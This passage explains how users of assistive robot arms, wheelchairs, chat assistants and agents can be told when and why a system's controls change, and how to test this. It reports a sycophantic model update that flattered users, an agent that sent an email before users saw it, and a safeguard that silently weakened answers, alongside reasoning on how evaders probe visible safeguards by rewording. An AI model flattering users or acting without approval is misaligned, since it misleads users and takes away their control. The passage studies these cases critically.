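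Users learn from this method which goal the system will infer from a push, but not which way the arm will move. They learn this only after they start pushing, and often need more than one attempt, so it comes too late for a user who is about to push a remapped joystick.

Explicit signals also tend to be clearer than movement. In *Do Robots Need Body Language?*, Cohen, Bharath and colleagues (2026) showed 210 people videos of a four-legged robot and asked what it would do next. Viewers were right about 14% of the time when the robot gave no signal, 44% when it leaned, crouched or gestured, 82% when a voice announced the action, and 88% when a sign did. Trust did not differ significantly between the signals. The comparison favours words, since the voice and the sign named the action and the researchers had not optimized the body movements for legibility. But a joystick user who needs to know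 that "forward" now means "tilt" has even less to interpret than the viewers who saw body movements, because the arm is stationary.

Pagliarani and colleagues recommend making a robot understandable mainly through its movement, and having it give way or ask when movement can't resolve an ambiguity. Even a clear movement can fail if the user doesn't know what it is for. Eight of the nine people who saw Jonnavittula and Losey's demonstrations adapted within one or two attempts. The ninth never adapted and kept pushing the opposite way to cancel the robot's guidance. The researchers think written instructions would have helped this person understand why the arm was changing course.

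## Explaining why the controls changed

The participant who kept pushing against Jonnavittula and Losey's robot could feel the arm changing course but apparently didn't know why. They could have learned the reason from an explanation, but not from a mere notification of the change. A good explanation also helps users predict the next change.

### What a reason adds

Suppose an arm switches to wrist mode whenever the gripper comes within 10 cm of a cup. A user who hears "wrist mode on" knows what the stick does now. But the gripper was near the cup, close to the table and moving slowly, and any of these could have triggered the change. The user can only find out which one did by experiencing more changes.

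If the message is "wrist mode on because the gripper is within 10 cm of the cup", the user can expect the same change at the next cup and can finish lifting the gripper before it gets that close. The user can also spot errors. If there is no cup nearby, the system has probably mistaken something else in the camera image for one.

*Effects of Multimodal Explanations for Autonomous Driving on Driving Performance, Cognitive Load* (2024), an experiment on teaching people to drive a racing line, shows the same difference between giving an instruction and explaining it. The instruction "to the left edge of the track" applies to one bend. If drivers also learn that this position reduces the traction needed to get around the curve, they can use that reasoning at other bends.

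The reasons that best help users predict control changes refer to something visible, such as the distance to the cup. "Because this mode is more useful here" gives users no condition to look out for, and "because confidence reached 0.8" gives an exact condition that they can't see. The system should also explain when the controls will change back, since a user who knows that wrist mode starts at 10 cm may not know whether it ends there too.

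### What drivers gained from reasons

Most of the controlled experiments involve cars. In *Why did my car just do that?*, Koo, Kwac and colleagues (2014) had 64 students steer a simulated car that braked by itself for obstacles. About a second before it braked, one group heard "Car is braking", another heard "Obstacle ahead", a third heard "Car is braking due to obstacle ahead", and a fourth heard nothing.

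Students who heard only that the car was braking drove off the edge of the road 2.8 times on average, compared with 1.1 times for those who also heard the reason. Hearing only "Obstacle ahead" made no difference to this compared with hearing nothing. Drivers rated the car more highly when the message mentioned the obstacle, but the message that gave both the action and the reason caused the most negative feelings. Koo and colleagues suspect that the combined message was too much to take in at once, and that "Car is braking" alone encouraged drivers to leave the driving to the car.

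The difference in driving is less certain than it looks. Only one of the six measures of safe driving showed a significant effect, and its p-value of about 0.011 would narrowly miss significance after a correction for six comparisons.

The preference for "Obstacle ahead" also doesn't carry over directly to a robot arm. A driver can feel the car braking and guess that it will brake for an obstacle. Someone steering an arm can't feel a change of mode, and can't work out from "the cup is near" that pushing left will now turn the wrist. The arm's message therefore has to start with what the stick now does, and can only add the reason after that.

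### Before the action or after it

*Look Who's Talking Now* (Du, Haspiel and colleagues, 2019) tested the timing of explanations with 32 people in a simulated self-driving car. Each person took four drives, each with three unexpected events, such as a police car approaching. On one drive the car explained its action 7 seconds beforehand, and on another within a second afterwards. On a third it gave the reason and asked for permission, and on the fourth it explained nothing.

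Trust ratings were significantly higher on the drive with the advance explanation than on any other. Taken together, the two drives with explanations but no request for permission were trusted no more than the silent one, so an explanation raised trust only when it came early. Anxiety and mental workload did not differ significantly.

Asking for permission did not increase trust further, and participants considered the car that asked less intelligent than the one that explained and then acted. In the study by Vogl and colleagues, however, army pilots reported more trust when they could refuse a handover. Unlike the people in the car, who were only watching, the pilots had their own tasks to protect.

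The advance message that Du and colleagues tested, "Oversized vehicle blocking roadway. Slowing down.", gave both a warning and a reason. They did not test a warning alone, so the gain in trust may have come from the 7 seconds' notice rather than the reason. The four drives also used different events, which could account for part of the difference. An assistive arm can seldom give that much notice, because at 10 cm a second it would travel 70 cm in 7 seconds, which is further than many reaches across a table.

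### Understanding rises more reliably than trust

Du and colleagues also describe an experiment by Körber and colleagues in which a car asked the driver to take over and gave the reason afterwards. Drivers felt they understood the system and its requests better, but did not trust it significantly more. *Why Not Explain?* reports a similar result from 101 people who judged events in automated driving. Explanations that gave causes improved their understanding and task performance, but did not directly improve trust.

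*Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares, 2025) finds the same pattern in research on autonomous ships that operators supervise from shore. It concludes that explanations improve understanding more consistently than they improve trust, and that their effect on trust depends on how reliable and predictable the system is, how well it supports the task, and what operators learned in earlier training. The review covers 100 studies but cites only a few of them for this conclusion. It also repeats a warning that most guidelines on trust and transparency are based on subjective experience instead of experiments.

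This pattern is no reason to give up on explanations for an assistive arm. A user who learns that the arm mistakes candles for cups ought to trust it less near candles, but a designer who judged explanations only by average trust would count that drop as a failure.

### Showing a wheelchair's reasons

*Head-Mounted Augmented Reality for Explainable Robotic Wheelchair Assistance*, by Zolotas, Elsdon and Demiris, describes a headset display for a user who is steering a wheelchair. The wheelchair follows the joystick unless the path ahead would hit something, in which case it substitutes a safer command. The headset draws the path that the driver's input would produce over the next two seconds, with green circles where it meets an obstacle. These circles show why the chair is about to intervene, which the driver of the Rolland wheelchair could not see. A green arrow shows the driver's command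 and a red one shows the corrected command. The headset also includes a rear-view display.

Sixteen people without disabilities, in two groups, drove the same indoor course four times. Both groups got faster with half an hour of practice, but the group without the graphics was faster in every round, including the fourth, when neither group had them. The groups may simply have differed in skill.

The drivers' opinions are more informative. They rated the rear-view display 4.1 out of 5, the arrows 3.1, and the path and the circles 2.4 each. Many misunderstood the arrows and wondered whether they should steer to match the red one. Some rarely noticed the graphics on the floor, because the headset could draw only within a narrow part of their view. The group with graphics spent about a third of the time facing the places where the circles appeared. The other group, with nothing else to look at,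 spent more than three-quarters of the time facing those places. The extra displays seem to have drawn people's attention away from the one that gave the reason.

A later experiment had a better result. In *Towards explainable shared control using augmented reality*, Zolotas and Demiris (2020) found that drivers recovered faster from incidents in which the chair behaved unexpectedly. An explanation should help most in these incidents, since drivers don't need one when the chair does what they expect.

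### Reasons take time to hear

The most practical objection is that users have no attention to spare while they steer. At 150 words a minute, a voice takes 1.2 seconds to say "wrist mode on" and 5.2 seconds to say the version that mentions the cup. In those extra four seconds, an arm moving at 10 cm a second travels 40 cm. In a study by Belsare and colleagues, spoken lists of possible goals distracted people who were steering an arm, and the panel that showed pilots why automation was taking over raised their workload.

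A shorter message solves part of the problem. "Cup near: wrist mode" takes 1.6 seconds and still names the trigger.

The user learns something new from a notification each time the mode changes, but a reason becomes less useful with repetition. If the arm always goes into wrist mode 10 cm from a cup, the user needs to hear the reason only until they have learned the rule. After that, with 30 such changes in a meal, including the reason would add two minutes of redundant messages to every meal. If the arm has several triggers for wrist mode, the reason can remain useful because the user may not be able to tell which one applied.

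### Reasons can make a mistake convincing

Kronhardt and colleagues feared that explanations would lead people to trust the system over their own judgment. The car experiments can't show whether they were right, because the automated car that Du and colleagues used always did something reasonable, so higher trust in it was never misplaced. Testing for overtrust would require a system that sometimes explains a wrong action, and there seems to be no such direct evidence for assistive arms.

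The closest evidence concerns users' confidence in their own understanding. *Dynamics of Mental Models* (Gebellí, Garell and colleagues, 2025) followed 31 nurses and nursing assistants for five weeks while a robot patrolled their patients' rooms. The robot sent alerts to their phones when it detected problems such as a fall or a closed door, and for some alerts they could press a button for an explanation. The staff repeatedly answered multiple-choice questions about what the robot would do and how it detected things, and said how sure they were of each answer.

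As staff spent more hours logged in to the app, they became more confident, even about features they had no way of learning about, while their answers about those features became less accurate. The analysis pools repeated questionnaires from the same people, which makes the trend look more certain than it is, and the study did not compare staff with and without explanations. Even so, it shows that people's confidence is poor evidence of how much they know.

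A reason can protect against overtrust if it shows what the system relied on. In one case, the robot reported that it had assumed a door was closed because it found no path into the room. A nurse who reads this can see that a trolley in the doorway would cause the same alert. "Door closed, 95% certain" would have sounded more authoritative but given the nurse nothing to check.

Checking the reason for a change won't catch every mistake, because the reason can be true even when the change is wrong. Suppose 20 of an assistive arm's 100 mode changes are wrong, 12 because the camera mistook something for a cup and 8 because the user wanted to keep lifting beside a real cup. Checking the reason could reveal the first 12. In the other 8, the stated reason is true, since the gripper is within 10 cm of a cup, and a user who treats it as a justification may accept a mode they don't want. Users therefore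 need a quick way to undo changes even when the system explains them.

### A plausible reason may not be the true one

An explanation can also sound sensible but be false. If an arm doesn't grasp a cup, "the cup is too far away" is believable, but the real cause may be that the camera hasn't found the cup. A user who believed the explanation would move the wheelchair closer, and the arm still wouldn't grasp the cup.

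Besch, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics*, tie the answer to the data that the robot acts on. Users of their wheelchair-mounted arm can ask questions such as "Why can you not grasp the greenish cup?" A language model looks for the answer in the robot's own records, in a fixed order:

1. Does the robot know this kind of object?
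2. Is the action in fact available now?
3. Has the robot located such an object in the room?
4. Is some condition for the action missing, such as a free gripper?

If none of these explains the problem, the system reports that nobody has trained the robot to do the action. If the user objects ("But the microwave is open!"), the system corrects its record.

In tests on a simulated copy of the robot, all 39 answers about objects the robot had failed to locate were correct, and so were 79% of the 33 answers about missing conditions. A model that saw the same images but not the robot's records did considerably worse. Many of the remaining errors came from odd names in the records. The robot listed a kitchen cabinet under its product name, "ikea bagganas", which the language model sometimes mistook for a bag. After the researchers added a list of translations, accuracy on missing conditions rose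 to 92%.

One of the researchers and the language model itself graded the answers, and no users took part, so the figures don't show whether the explanations help anyone. Besch and colleagues also had an advantage that many designers lack, because explicit rules decide which actions their robot offers. When a neural network chooses the control mapping, there may be no such rule to look up. A language model can still produce a fluent reason for the choice, but it may not be the real one.

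Designers can test a stated reason for a control change by changing only the condition it refers to. If the arm switches to wrist mode because the gripper is within 10 cm of the cup, it should not switch when the same movement is replayed with the cup 15 cm away. If it still switches, the reason is wrong or incomplete.

Incomplete reasons are probably the more common problem. Suppose the arm also requires 80% confidence that the user wants the cup. During a meal, the gripper comes within 10 cm of the cup 20 times, and the arm changes mode on 14 of them. Each explanation is true, but a user who relies on it will predict the wrong mode 6 times out of 20. The designer could add the second condition to the message, but the user can't see the arm's confidence. It may be better to drop the confidence condition and accept a few more unwanted changes, because users can learn the simpler rule.

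### Choosing when to explain

| Occasion | What to give the user | Example |
|---|---|---|
| While steering | The new effect of the stick, with a short reason if it affects the next few seconds | "Wrist mode off: cup out of view" |
| On request, or after the task | What triggered the change, and how to reverse or prevent it | "Wrist mode began when the gripper was 10 cm from the cup. It ends when you move further away." |
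| In training | The full rule, its exceptions and the mistakes the system tends to make | "It sometimes takes a candle for a cup." |

During the task, an explanation is most useful when the arm departs from a rule the user has learned. For example, a user who expects wrist mode near the cup and doesn't get it needs to know that the camera no longer has the cup in view. Otherwise, they may look for a fault in the joystick. New users can start with an explanation of every change and turn explanations off once they can predict the changes.

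Zhang and colleagues propose that the system adjust the detail and timing of explanations to the risk and the operator's workload. This is reasonable for explaining why the controls changed, but risky for notifying the user that they changed. If an arm gives no notice whenever it estimates that the user is busy, the user may take the silence to mean that nothing has changed. Notices of changes should therefore follow a fixed rule, even if explanations don't.

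Explanations on request take none of the user's attention until the user wants one, but users can't ask about a change they didn't notice, so the system has to notify them first. It can then answer their questions from the same record that a technician needs, provided the record includes the distances at the moment of the change, because the gripper will have moved by the time the user asks.

Rules that stay the same belong in training, where users can move the gripper back and forth across the 10 cm line and watch the mode change. But training doesn't guarantee understanding, as pilots' misunderstandings of their own aircraft showed. Gebellí and colleagues questioned 19 care staff before and after a hands-on session. Correct answers about the features it covered rose from 13% to 42%. On features it didn't cover, accuracy hardly changed, but confidence rose from 0.16 to 0.41 on a scale from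 0 to 1. Trainers should therefore tell users which of the arm's behaviours the session didn't cover, and check their understanding by having them predict what the arm will do, not by asking whether they understand.

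## Silent changes in chat assistants and software agents

People who use a chat assistant, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude, also learn a control mapping, in this case between their written requests, or prompts, and what the assistant writes or does. They find out by practice which wording gets a short answer, which gets working code, and which topics the assistant avoids.

This mapping can change in at least four ways. The company can update the language model, the program that turns the prompt into a reply. Software called a router can send the prompt to a different model. A safety measure can substitute a weaker model for some requests. An agent, an assistant that can act on files, accounts and settings, can also change something that affects what later inputs do. Suppose an agent tidies a spreadsheet and switches its dates from day-first to month-first. The next day the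 user types 3/4, meaning 3 April, and the spreadsheet records 4 March.

Nobody can write the mapping from prompts to behaviour as a matrix, and users never know it exactly. Arrows beside a gripper can show what each joystick movement will do, but a company that announces which model is answering still can't show what every prompt will now do. However, someone reading a reply can easily spare a second for a one-line notice above it, unlike someone steering a fork.

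### An update that seemed too small to announce

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model for most ChatGPT users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. Its replies flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives along with the user's text) to reduce the problem. On Monday it began to restore the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. A user who repeated the same request during that week could therefore have reached the old model, the new one, the new one with different instructions, and then the old one again.

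OpenAI did not announce the update because it expected the change to be fairly subtle, and it concedes that its release notes contained too little information. But an announcement could not have warned users about the sycophancy, because OpenAI didn't know about it. The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, and the company released the update.

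A plain notice that the model had changed might still have helped. Someone whose business plan suddenly got lavish praise would have had reason to suspect the model before concluding that the plan was brilliant.

The case also shows why a company can't rely on complaints to find a harmful change. Unlike a wrong joystick movement, a flattering reply may please the user. The update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI believes this helped weaken the signal that had limited sycophancy.

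OpenAI promised to announce future updates, even subtle ones, and to list known limitations. It also decided that problems with a model's behaviour could block a release. A year later, Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) reported that OpenAI had announced a new default model, GPT-5.5 Instant, with changes as small as fewer unnecessary emoji. Paid users could keep the previous model for three months while they learned the new mapping. This announcement doesn't prove that OpenAI has announced every update since its promise.

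### A router that users couldn't see

OpenAI publicly disclosed the switching in GPT-5. Its *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025), published on 7 August, explained that a router would choose between a fast model and a slower one that reasons for longer. The choice depended on the type of conversation, its complexity, the tools it needed, and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". Once users reached their usage limits, smaller versions took over.

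Users therefore knew that the system switched models, but not which model had written a particular reply. They would also have had trouble learning the rule for switching, because OpenAI kept training the router on signals such as when people switched models by hand. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a system has a router. William Falcon, the head of Lightning AI, told Fortune (2025) that GPT-4 might already have used one.

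OpenAI retired several older models from ChatGPT at the same time, with no overlap period for users. According to release notes quoted in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* (Willison, 2025), old GPT-4o conversations would now open in GPT-5. Willison, a software developer, expected experienced users to dislike the router because it made responses "much less predictable".

The next day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted in a post reproduced by Willison (2025) that the router had been broken for part of the previous day, so GPT-5 "seemed way dumber". People had judged the new model partly by a router fault that they couldn't see on their screens.

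Altman promised to show more clearly which model was answering and to make the slower reasoning easier to select. By 12 August, GPT-4o was back in the menu for all paid users, and he promised plenty of notice before any future removal. Heise's *GPT-5 too unfriendly* reports that users could now also choose between GPT-5's modes themselves.

The backlash is poor evidence of how much the lack of warning alone upset people. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes people who had grown attached to GPT-4o and felt bereft without it. A warning would have softened that loss but not prevented it. People who complain on forums also aren't a representative sample of the roughly 700 million who used ChatGPT each week at the time.

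In September 2025, OpenAI began testing another router, which could send sensitive or emotional messages to a different model. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that the switch applied to one message at a time and that ChatGPT would name the active model when asked. Subscribers quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* complained about "silent overrides", which they could not turn off.

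Naming the model on request helps only users who have noticed a switch, and even they may get the wrong answer. The question "Which model are you?" is a new message, so the router may send it back to the default model. The assistant would then correctly name the default model, but the user wouldn't learn which model wrote the previous reply.

OpenAI later removed the router's main function for some users. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* quotes a release note of 11 December 2025 announcing the end of automatic switching to reasoning for free users and subscribers to the low-cost Go plan, who got GPT-5.2 Instant by default instead. This made the system easier to predict, but hard questions no longer went to a stronger model automatically. Gizmodo attributed the decision to cost, so it doesn't show that OpenAI had found routing too confusing.

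### Telling a substitution from a bad answer

A language model can give different answers to the same prompt even when nobody has changed anything. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that experts who tested Claude Mythos 5 on chemistry listed among its weaknesses that its estimates varied when they repeated a prompt. A joystick with a rotated mapping misses by the same angle every time, but a weaker model may only fail more often.

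Suppose the usual model answers a certain kind of request correctly 90% of the time, and a substitute does so 70% of the time. A user who suspects a substitution after three or more wrong answers in ten will be wrong about 7% of the time when the usual model is answering, and will miss a real substitution about 38% of the time. The user must also be able to recognize a wrong answer and have ten similar requests answered by the same model, which may never happen if a router selects a model for each message.

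Speed can be a better clue. In *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?*, a forum post from February 2026, a subscriber to OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, wrote that it had suddenly become much slower and felt different. The subscriber turned on the logs and found that an older model, GPT-5.2, was answering. In another thread, *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a user quoted a notice in which OpenAI attributed such rerouting to cybersecurity checks. OpenAI planned to notify users but had not yet done so everywhere.

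Most people won't read a log, and they may not see any other sign of the change for a long time. If a robotic arm tilts a cup when it should lift it, the user sees the error within about a second. Code from a weaker model may run for weeks before it fails, so immediate notice of the change is much more valuable.

### A safeguard designed to be invisible

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with two kinds of safeguards. If automated checks flagged a request on a topic such as cybersecurity or biology, an older model, Opus 4.8, answered it and the user got a notice. But if the request seemed aimed at building the most advanced language models, Fable 5 gave weaker help without notifying the user.

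*If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the original passage, which lists methods including altering the prompt, steering the model's internal activity, and adjusting a small part of the model. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations. Anthropic had disclosed the rule on page 13 of a 319-page document, but users couldn't tell when it applied to them.

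The average is low, but the effect on a few users could be large. If 0.1% of organizations accounted for all the affected traffic and each sent an average number of requests, the safeguard would weaken the answers to about 30% of their requests. If they sent ten times the average, it would be 3%. In the 30% case, if 5% of ordinary answers and 80% of weakened ones were bad, about 87% of the bad answers at these organizations would come from the safeguard. At the other organizations, none would. Users in either group couldn't tell whether the safeguard was affecting them.

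Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that critics feared the secrecy would prevent academics from measuring the model properly. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert objected to a model that "gets less intelligent automatically without notifying me". Others opposed the restriction whether or not Anthropic announced it.

After a backlash, Anthropic agreed on the evening of 10 June to make the restriction visible, but did not remove it. "We made the wrong tradeoff," a spokesperson told Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*. The company would now show users when it sent a flagged request to Opus 4.8, and would give a reason to developers who use the model through its API, the interface for other companies' software.

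Anthropic's fuller explanation, reproduced by Willison (2026) in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, contains the best argument for silent safeguards. Anthropic says that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. It says an invisible one can target requests more narrowly and make fewer mistakes, which let the company release the model sooner.

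Probing works because an evader who sees a notice knows that the attempt has failed. If one rewording in 50 gets through, they need about 50 attempts on average, and they can tell at once which one worked because no notice appears. Without notices, they have to judge the quality of every answer. A robot arm doesn't have this problem, since its user has no reason to trick it into staying in wrist mode.

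But people who can build a leading language model can often run the code they get and measure how well it works. A student who gets the same weak answer may conclude that the method is no good. Silence could therefore mislead honest users for longer than the people it is meant to stop.

Visible safeguards also have a drawback, since they may have to be broader. In the revised system card, Anthropic acknowledges that it put robustness and coverage first and still had to make its checks more precise. When an Understanding AI journalist asked "What is protein?" on 10 June, the safeguards switched the journalist to the weaker model, though Fable 5 soon answered the question normally.

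Users may be better off with frequent visible mistakes than with rare hidden ones. If an honest user loses a minute to a labelled downgrade and an hour to a hidden one, a safeguard that labels its downgrades can make 60 times as many mistakes before it wastes more of users' time.

### What the companies now disclose

Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* describes the rules for Fable 5 and 5.1 as of September 2026. When a check blocks a request, an Opus model normally answers, and the user sees a notice and a label with that model's name. The conversation then stays on Opus until the user switches back. Users can turn this substitution off. A blocked request then pauses the conversation, and they decide what to do next.

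These rules give the user a notification, a lasting display and a way to undo the change, all of which an assistive arm also needs. The cause of a switch can still be hard to find, because text that the user never typed can trigger it. The checks cover everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memories. The driver of the wheelchair that braked for obstacles out of sight had a similar problem.

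OpenAI's published commitments vary with the situation. For instance, in its developer guidance, OpenAI promises an error code if it revokes access over suspected cyber misuse.

| Situation | What the user or developer gets |
|---|---|
| A check blocks a request to Fable 5 or 5.1 in Claude's apps | A notice, a label naming the model that answered, and a setting to stop substitutions |
| A check blocks a request to Fable 5 through the API | A refusal with a reason, and a substitute only if the developer has opted in |
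| ChatGPT reroutes a sensitive message (September 2025) | The name of the active model, if the user asks |
| OpenAI revokes API access over suspected cyber misuse | An error code |
| GPT-5 refuses a request | The reason and a safe alternative |
| GPT-5 gives only part of an answer | No specific promise in the launch post |

The last row matters because a partial answer can look complete. OpenAI trained GPT-5 to give as much help as it safely can, which sometimes means answering only part of a question or answering only in general terms. In its launch post, OpenAI promises that the model will give reasons for refusals, but not that it will indicate when it has left something out. A line like "I've left out the quantities" would stop users from mistaking the answer for a full one. It would also reveal less to someone trying to evade the limit than an explanation of exactly what triggered it.

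### When the assistant acts for the user

Users can't learn what an agent has done to their files or accounts from a label with the model's name. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) studied this in *Assistant or Actor?* with 20 computer science undergraduates and OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can read and write files, run commands and send messages. The students completed five tasks using invented documents and a test email account, and rated the agent after each one on scales from 1 to 5.

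| Task | Success | Trust | Wanted the agent to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check an assignment before submission | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

All 20 students objected that the agent had sent the email without showing it to them first. One said they had told it to send the email, but still thought it should have waited for a person to review the text. Pochampally and colleagues call this "delegation regret", meaning that users accept the quality of the work but regret that the agent acted without their approval.

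The ratings don't show how much trust a preview would have restored, because nobody used a version with one. Everyone also did the tasks in the same order, and the email had the lowest score for success, so poorer work may explain part of the drop in trust. The evidence that the students wanted to be asked for approval is more convincing. That wish was significantly stronger for the email than for every other task, and the students gave the same reason in their comments.

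High stakes alone did not have this effect. Submitting the wrong assignment could hurt a student's grade, but the agent only recommended a file, and the student could check it before submitting it. Sending an email, by contrast, reaches another person and can't be undone.

The scheduling task came closer to a silent change. The agent saved a file that it hadn't mentioned, and eight students were surprised to find it. Average trust was still about the same as in the task of finding the deadline, but the researchers give only the average for all 20 students, so the eight may have trusted the agent less than the others did. An extra file is easy to delete, and it didn't change what the students' next request would do. The study therefore doesn't measure how a silent change of mapping affects trust.

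Pochampally and colleagues recommend that an agent show a preview and ask for confirmation before taking an action that others will see or that the user can't undo. The preview is a form of feedforward that suits agents well, because a draft email, for example, shows exactly what the recipient will get. For minor side effects, they suggest a running log, but warn that people may ignore one with too much detail.

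A changed setting falls between the two. It is usually easy to reverse, but its effect may appear days later and in another program, as with the spreadsheet that swapped the day and the month. When the agent finishes the task, it should therefore report the old value, the new value and how to change it back, and keep that message where the user can find it later.

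## Testing whether users can predict the system

Designers can test four versions of their own assistive arm to measure how much harm silent changes do, since they can't look this up.

### Four versions of the same arm

Suppose a robot arm has two modes. In table mode, pushing the stick forward moves the hand straight away from the user. In gripper mode, the same push moves the hand in the direction the gripper points. People can fetch a cup in either mode, but gripper mode makes the last few centimetres easier. The designer therefore wants the arm to switch to gripper mode when the hand comes within 10 cm of the cup.

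| | Silent | Signalled |
|---|---|---|
| **Controls stay fixed** | A: the arm stays in table mode and gives no signal | B: the arm stays in table mode, and a voice says "table mode" at 10 cm |
| **Controls change** | C: the arm goes into gripper mode at 10 cm and gives no signal | D: the arm goes into gripper mode at 10 cm, and a voice says "gripper mode" |

In both signalled versions, the voice names the current mode at the same point and volume. Announcing a change would be false when the controls stay fixed, and would teach participants to ignore the voice. Any difference between the fixed versions with and without the voice is then due to the voice interrupting participants.

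Comparing the two signalled versions shows how the change affects people who know about it, including whether it helps them. The difference between the two changing versions is the effect of not signalling the change.

The changes must be the same in both changing versions. This is harder to arrange when the system infers a goal, because seeing the inferred goal can change how people steer. A fixed trigger, such as the 10 cm line, avoids this problem.

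The design also works for a chat assistant. The change could be a switch to a different model, and the signal could be a label that names the model in use.

### Asking what the next push will do

The most direct test is to stop the task and ask the user, "If you push forward now, where will the hand go?" Researchers who study pilots and drivers similarly freeze a simulation and ask what is happening and what will happen next. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (Moens, Lydon and colleagues, 2026) compared such methods using 14 systematic reviews. The best-known freezing technique detected an expected difference between conditions in 85.5% of 152 studies, and in 94% of the 64 studies that used it as intended. The leading method of asking questions while the task continues did so in 64%.

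The pauses should come at random times. Liu and colleagues always paused their simulation halfway, so participants could have learned when to expect the question. The designer should also hide any mode display during the pause, because people might check it to answer the question even if they wouldn't have checked it before a push. If stopping a real arm mid-task is unsafe, the designer can ask the questions in a simulator or while the gripper is empty and well away from the user.

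Some correct answers are lucky guesses. If p is the share of correct answers and g is the share that guessing would produce, then

corrected score = (p − g) / (1 − g)

A score of 0 means users predict no better than by guessing, and 1 means they are always right. With two possible goals, g is 0.5. The 54% that Liu and colleagues found with standard assistance becomes (0.54 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.08, and the 96% with moderately legible motion becomes 0.92. The 54% came from 100 answers, too few to distinguish 0.08 from zero. With four possible goals, 54% would give a corrected score of 0.39, so raw percentages aren't comparable between tests with different numbers of options.

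A score well below zero is a sign of mode confusion. If 26% of answers are right just after a silent change, the corrected score is −0.48. People who were merely unsure would get about half right, so most of these participants must still believe the old mapping applies.

Participants asked which goal the system has inferred can answer by naming their own goal. If the system is right 90% of the time, doing so gives them a score of 0.80. The test should therefore include trials in which the system pursues the wrong goal, and the designer should score them separately.

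### An invented example

Invented results for 40 people who used all four versions might look like this:

| Version (invented data) | Correct predictions | Corrected score | Time per task | Trust, from 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, silent | 92% | 0.84 | 40 s | 5.3 |
| Fixed, signalled | 94% | 0.88 | 42 s | 5.2 |
| Changing, silent | 58% | 0.16 | 50 s | 5.1 |
| Changing, signalled | 90% | 0.80 | 39 s | 5.2 |

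The changing version with a signal is the fastest of the four, although the changing versions average 44.5 seconds and the fixed ones 41. A reviewer who looked only at these averages might advise against changing the controls. The signal saves 11 seconds when the controls change and adds 2 seconds when they don't. This is an interaction, meaning that the effect of one factor depends on the other, and its size is 11 − (−2) = 13 seconds. If the voice is equally distracting in both cases, the information in it saves 13 seconds.

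The signal also raises prediction scores by 0.64 when the controls change and by 0.04 when they don't. Accuracy may have dropped more sharply than the 58% suggests. If participants answered half the questions before the change and half after it, they might have got 90% right before and 26% after. Trust hardly differs between the versions, so a trust questionnaire alone would not have revealed the problem.

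To analyse real results, the designer can calculate the interaction for each person and report the average with its confidence interval. Because an interaction combines four measurements instead of the two in a simple comparison, estimating it with the same precision takes about twice as many people.

### Noticing, correcting and working harder

The time to notice a change runs from the change until the user stops the arm or says that something is different. Some people never notice. In *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* (Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues, 2020), people supervised a simulated car that sometimes began to drift without warning. In about 14% of the analysed trials, the driver had not taken over by the end of the 15 seconds that each trial lasted.

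Leaving out trials in which the user hadn't noticed the change by the end makes a system look safer than it is. If eight people notice a change after 2 seconds and two still haven't noticed after 15, the average for those who noticed is 2 seconds, but the average for everyone is at least 4.6. It is better to report the share of people who had noticed after 1 second, 2 seconds and so on.

Reaction speed is also a poor measure of safety on its own. A two-second delay may be harmless above an empty table, but an arm moving at 10 cm a second travels 20 cm in that time, which is too far if the fork is 15 cm from someone's face. Mole and colleagues therefore measured how much time remained before the car would leave the road. For an arm, the designer can record how far the hand was from the nearest hazard when the user stepped in. The designer should also count false alarms in the fixed versions,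 since someone who keeps stopping the arm for no reason will catch every change quickly.

Corrective inputs are the user's attempts to correct the system. Belsare and colleagues measured them by counting how often the inferred goal changed. On an arm that doesn't infer goals, the designer could count pushes that reverse the previous push within a second. Either count can include inputs from people who are exploring the controls or have changed their minds, and it misses people who have given up trying to correct the system.

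Liu and colleagues define control effort as the average strength of the user's input:

control effort = (1/n) · Σ ‖uₜ‖

Here uₜ is the user's input at moment t, ‖uₜ‖ is its strength, and n is the number of moments in the trial. Effort falls when a user lets a helpful arm take over, but also when a confused user stops to think, so the designer should report pauses and total time alongside effort.

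A workload questionnaire measures how demanding the task felt, but not what made it demanding. If users rate the signalled version as demanding even when the controls stay fixed, the signal itself is probably the cause.

### Why a high trust score is not success

According to *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, the most common trust questionnaire is a 12-item checklist by Jian and colleagues. Some items measure distrust, such as whether the system is deceptive, so researchers have to reverse those ratings before calculating a single score. On a seven-point scale, a 2 for "deceptive" becomes a 6.

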